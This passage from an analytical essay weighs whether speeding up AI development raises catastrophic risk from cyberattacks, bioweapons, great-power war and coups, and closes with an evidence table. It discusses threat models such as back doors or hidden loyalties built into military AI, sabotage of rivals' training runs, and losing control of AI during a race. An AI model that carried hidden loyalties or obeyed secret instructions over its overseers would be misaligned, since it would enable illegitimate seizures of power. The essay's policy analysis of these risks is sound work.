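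Defenders have been getting faster too. Horne noted that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. But a repair helps only once someone installs it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that critical infrastructure can run unrepaired software for years or even decades, because operators can't interrupt the service, depend on old programs or bought their software from companies that no longer exist. A frequently updated web browser is close to the second row of the table, and an old water treatment plant is close to the last. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, since autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on.

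A pause at the leading companies would do little about the attacks reported this autumn, because the criminals use open models they already have. It could delay the next generation of attack tools and give the water plant time to replace its software. But it would also delay better defensive tools, so the rise in attacks doesn't by itself show that slower development would be safer.

### Biological weapons

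A pandemic could kill far more people than hacking, but there is much less evidence about AI's role in causing one. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some leading systems without safeguards already outperform experts on numerous virology tests. They fear that AI could guide a small group through work that used to require specialists. Their example of such a group is Aum Shinrikyo, whose subway attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000.

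Aum also tried biological weapons. In 1993, it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one used in vaccines, and nobody died. The cult failed even though it was determined and had money, laboratories and trained scientists. AI might supply some of the missing expertise. But a virology test measures how well a model answers questions, and a person who gets good answers still needs equipment and practical skill.

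Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Black Death, which killed around half of Europe's population, to show how deadly a disease can be. Neither this nor the subway attack involved AI. Their evidence on AI concerns models' knowledge, so an AI-assisted pandemic is still a forecast. The forecast is serious because pathogens copy themselves, so a small release can grow into a global disaster while researchers are still looking for a treatment.

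Nielsen thinks that humanity, under its present institutions, will probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions that a small group could follow to cause a catastrophe. He also thinks superintelligence would greatly hasten the discovery. He acknowledges the weakness of his case, which rests on intuitions that physicists and chemists tend to share but economists often don't. He adds that detailed examples can't settle the matter, because any route to disaster that someone can describe today didn't take superhuman intelligence to find.

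Whether a discovery leads to ruin depends on what else exists at the time. A virus might devastate one population but barely affect another that is already immune. Nielsen makes the same point about long-range missiles, which are less dangerous if an effective shield is built before many countries have them. The order in which technologies arrive can therefore matter as much as how quickly they arrive. Faster work on vaccines would make people safer even if it used the same AI methods as dangerous research.

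Defenders could nevertheless fall behind most easily in biology if development speeds up. AI can design a molecule in hours, but people still have to test a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and distribute them. If those steps take as long as they do now, the ability to cause outbreaks could grow much faster than the ability to stop them. A superintelligence might shorten these steps considerably, as Bostrom hopes. But Nielsen also considers recipes that no defence would work against, and launching a superintelligence early wouldn't end that danger unless it could keep people from using such recipes at all.

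### War over a decisive lead

Countries might fight over superintelligence before anyone has built it. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI-designed cyberweapon that lets one state dominate its rivals without threatening their nuclear forces. They also imagine technology that reveals every missile submarine, or an effective missile defence. Either the submarine detection or the missile defence could take away a rival's ability to retaliate, and the rival might attack before that happened.

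People have considered such attacks before. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, so these cases show both that fear of a rising rival can make war tempting and that governments can resist the temptation.

Faster AI development makes a lead more valuable. Hendrycks and colleagues describe automated AI research that fits a decade of progress into a year. At that pace, a country six months behind its rival would be as far behind as a country five years behind today. It would also have little time to find out what the rival was doing or to negotiate.

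"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government might begin by spying on a rival's developers. It could then secretly corrupt their training runs, openly attack the cooling or power of their data centres and, if those failed, fire missiles at the buildings. Moving the data centres deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and would still leave them open to hackers and disloyal staff.

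If the threat of sabotage works, it deters any country from racing for dominance and may postpone superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that sabotage doesn't turn into war. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities without starting a war, is one modern precedent. But a great power might react very differently to an attack on a project it thought its survival depended on. And because AI-assisted cyberattacks can be hard to trace, it might retaliate against the wrong country.

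Competition can also raise the risk of takeover. Leaders who fear defeat might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of their AI. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

All this makes a sudden race look dangerous, but slower development wouldn't end the rivalry. Two countries could spend 20 years suspecting each other of secret work, with some chance of war each year. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a race is dangerous, but they don't estimate how much a faster one raises the yearly chance of war. Their argument is stronger against one country racing ahead in secret than against fast progress that several countries share and can inspect.

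### Seizing power with obedient AI

A small group might use AI to take over its own country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, warns that automated armies could make coups more likely. In its examples, company insiders build secret instructions into military AI, a foreign enemy hacks it, or a head of government uses it to stay in power illegally.

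*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian control of the armed forces could fail, draws on research that treats a coup as a coordination problem among soldiers. Whether a unit obeys depends partly on who seems to be in control and how much support the plotters appear to have. Plotters who controlled a robot army through a back door could command it whether or not they seemed likely to win.

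Governments have often protected themselves by dividing armed force among rival organisations. The study argues that the digital equivalent helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. If the army, the police and the presidential guard all used models from one company, for example, a few of its employees might be able to paralyse all three.

The same study notes that elected leaders who expand their own powers now cause democratic decline more often than classic coups do. Digital surveillance and control of information already help rulers suppress opposition, while a coup by an automated army is still a forecast.

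Fast growth can turn a small lead into a large one. If two groups follow the same path of economic growth a year apart, the leader is 3% richer when the economy grows by 3% a year, but twice as rich when it doubles every year. The Forethought paper warns that a company or country could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, for instance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its own favour. Faster development would also give legislators less time to decide whom military AI must obey, and auditors less time to check it for hidden loyalties.

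Bostrom's argument for shortening the dangerous period is weaker here. An aligned superintelligence might stop a pandemic, but it would also be the best tool a usurper could have. Much of the danger therefore comes with the launch, and launching earlier doesn't reduce it. But slow development gives a ruler more time to gradually suppress opposition with ordinary AI. People now alive might face long lives under a cruel government rather than death, so counting deaths would understate the harm.

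### Growing out of danger

Some economists think economic growth can make humanity safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), as Bostrom summarises it, suggests that the world is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth may raise the danger at first, but it also shortens this period, and in the model it can improve humanity's chance of surviving in the long run.

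The model relies on people spending a larger share of their income on safety as they get richer. They do this because extra consumption is worth less and less to them, as in Jones's model of AI. Robert Hall and Jones used this reasoning in 2007 to explain why richer societies spend a growing share of their income on health. Aschenbrenner applies it to protection against existential risk.

His conclusion is about humanity's survival and doesn't automatically apply to people alive today. Suppose, as an invented example, slow growth carries a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe for 100 years, while fast growth carries a 2% yearly chance for 30 years. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 37% with slow growth and 55% with fast growth. But someone with 40 years left to live has a 33% chance of facing a catastrophe with slow growth and 45% with fast growth. Fast growth is therefore worse for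 that person, unless it also brings medicine that lets them live much longer.

People may also fail to buy safety they can afford. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, even though ordinary precautions would stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. When an organisation saves money on security, its customers often suffer part of the damage. Extra wealth helps only if people have a reason to spend it on protection, and faster growth doesn't necessarily give them one.

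### How slowing down could cause conflict

Bostrom thinks a pause could go wrong in ways that involve conflict. A campaign for one might alert governments to AI's military importance and so intensify their competition. After an international agreement, some countries might secretly cheat, and others might start a conflict by accusing them of it. A ban might push the work towards less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. Exempting the armed forces could shift more research towards weapons and make a coup more likely.

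A pause could also damage the economy. Bostrom suggests that people might then see the world as a struggle over limited resources and become more hostile towards other groups. Some campaigners might turn to violence. During the pause, people would also remain exposed to dangerous uses of existing AI that a more advanced system could have helped prevent.

Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these dangers is, and he notes that calls for a pause could also do good, for example by prompting governments to prepare. Several of the dangers also apply to racing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a secretive American project to build superintelligence would alarm China and provoke countermeasures, much as Bostrom fears that a badly designed agreement might cause conflict.

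Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a voluntary moratorium and unrestricted development. They oppose the moratorium because they think that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and that no country would trust the others to comply without verification. Someone who accepts their whole argument should want inspections and security however fast AI develops, and shouldn't cite it as a general argument for racing or for stopping.

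### Evidence for each route

The reply to the case for faster development holds only if speed raises the yearly danger by more than it reduces the time people are exposed to it. The relevant evidence is different for misuse and for war.

| Route | What would show that speed is making people less safe | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Attackers exploit new flaws increasingly far ahead of repairs | Attacks have risen since September, but good practice stops nearly all of them |
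| Biological weapons | AI helps novices succeed in real laboratory work sooner than vaccines and screening improve | Models beat experts on tests of knowledge, and some defences are slow |
| War | Leads become decisive before countries can inspect each other's projects | Governments have considered preventive attacks, but there is no measured effect of faster AI |
| Seizure of power | Armies automate before they have checks on whom the AI obeys | Digital surveillance helps rulers, but coups by automated armies are a forecast |

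Biology offers the most plausible case that faster development would increase the total danger, because vaccines depend on slow physical work. The data are best for cyberattacks, but they don't show attackers outpacing well-run defences. The arguments about war and the seizure of power are credible, but nobody can reliably quantify those risks. Misuse therefore isn't enough reason to reject step 5, which favours faster development.

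It is a much better reason to reject step 6, which makes AI safety a low priority. Companies that synthesise DNA can refuse orders for known pathogens, AI developers can protect their models from theft, and governments can track advanced chips, all without delaying a launch. In the ten-year example, halving the yearly danger from 2% to 1% would cut the total from 18% to just under 10%. Shortening the ten years to four would cut it slightly more, and doing both would reduce it to about 4%.
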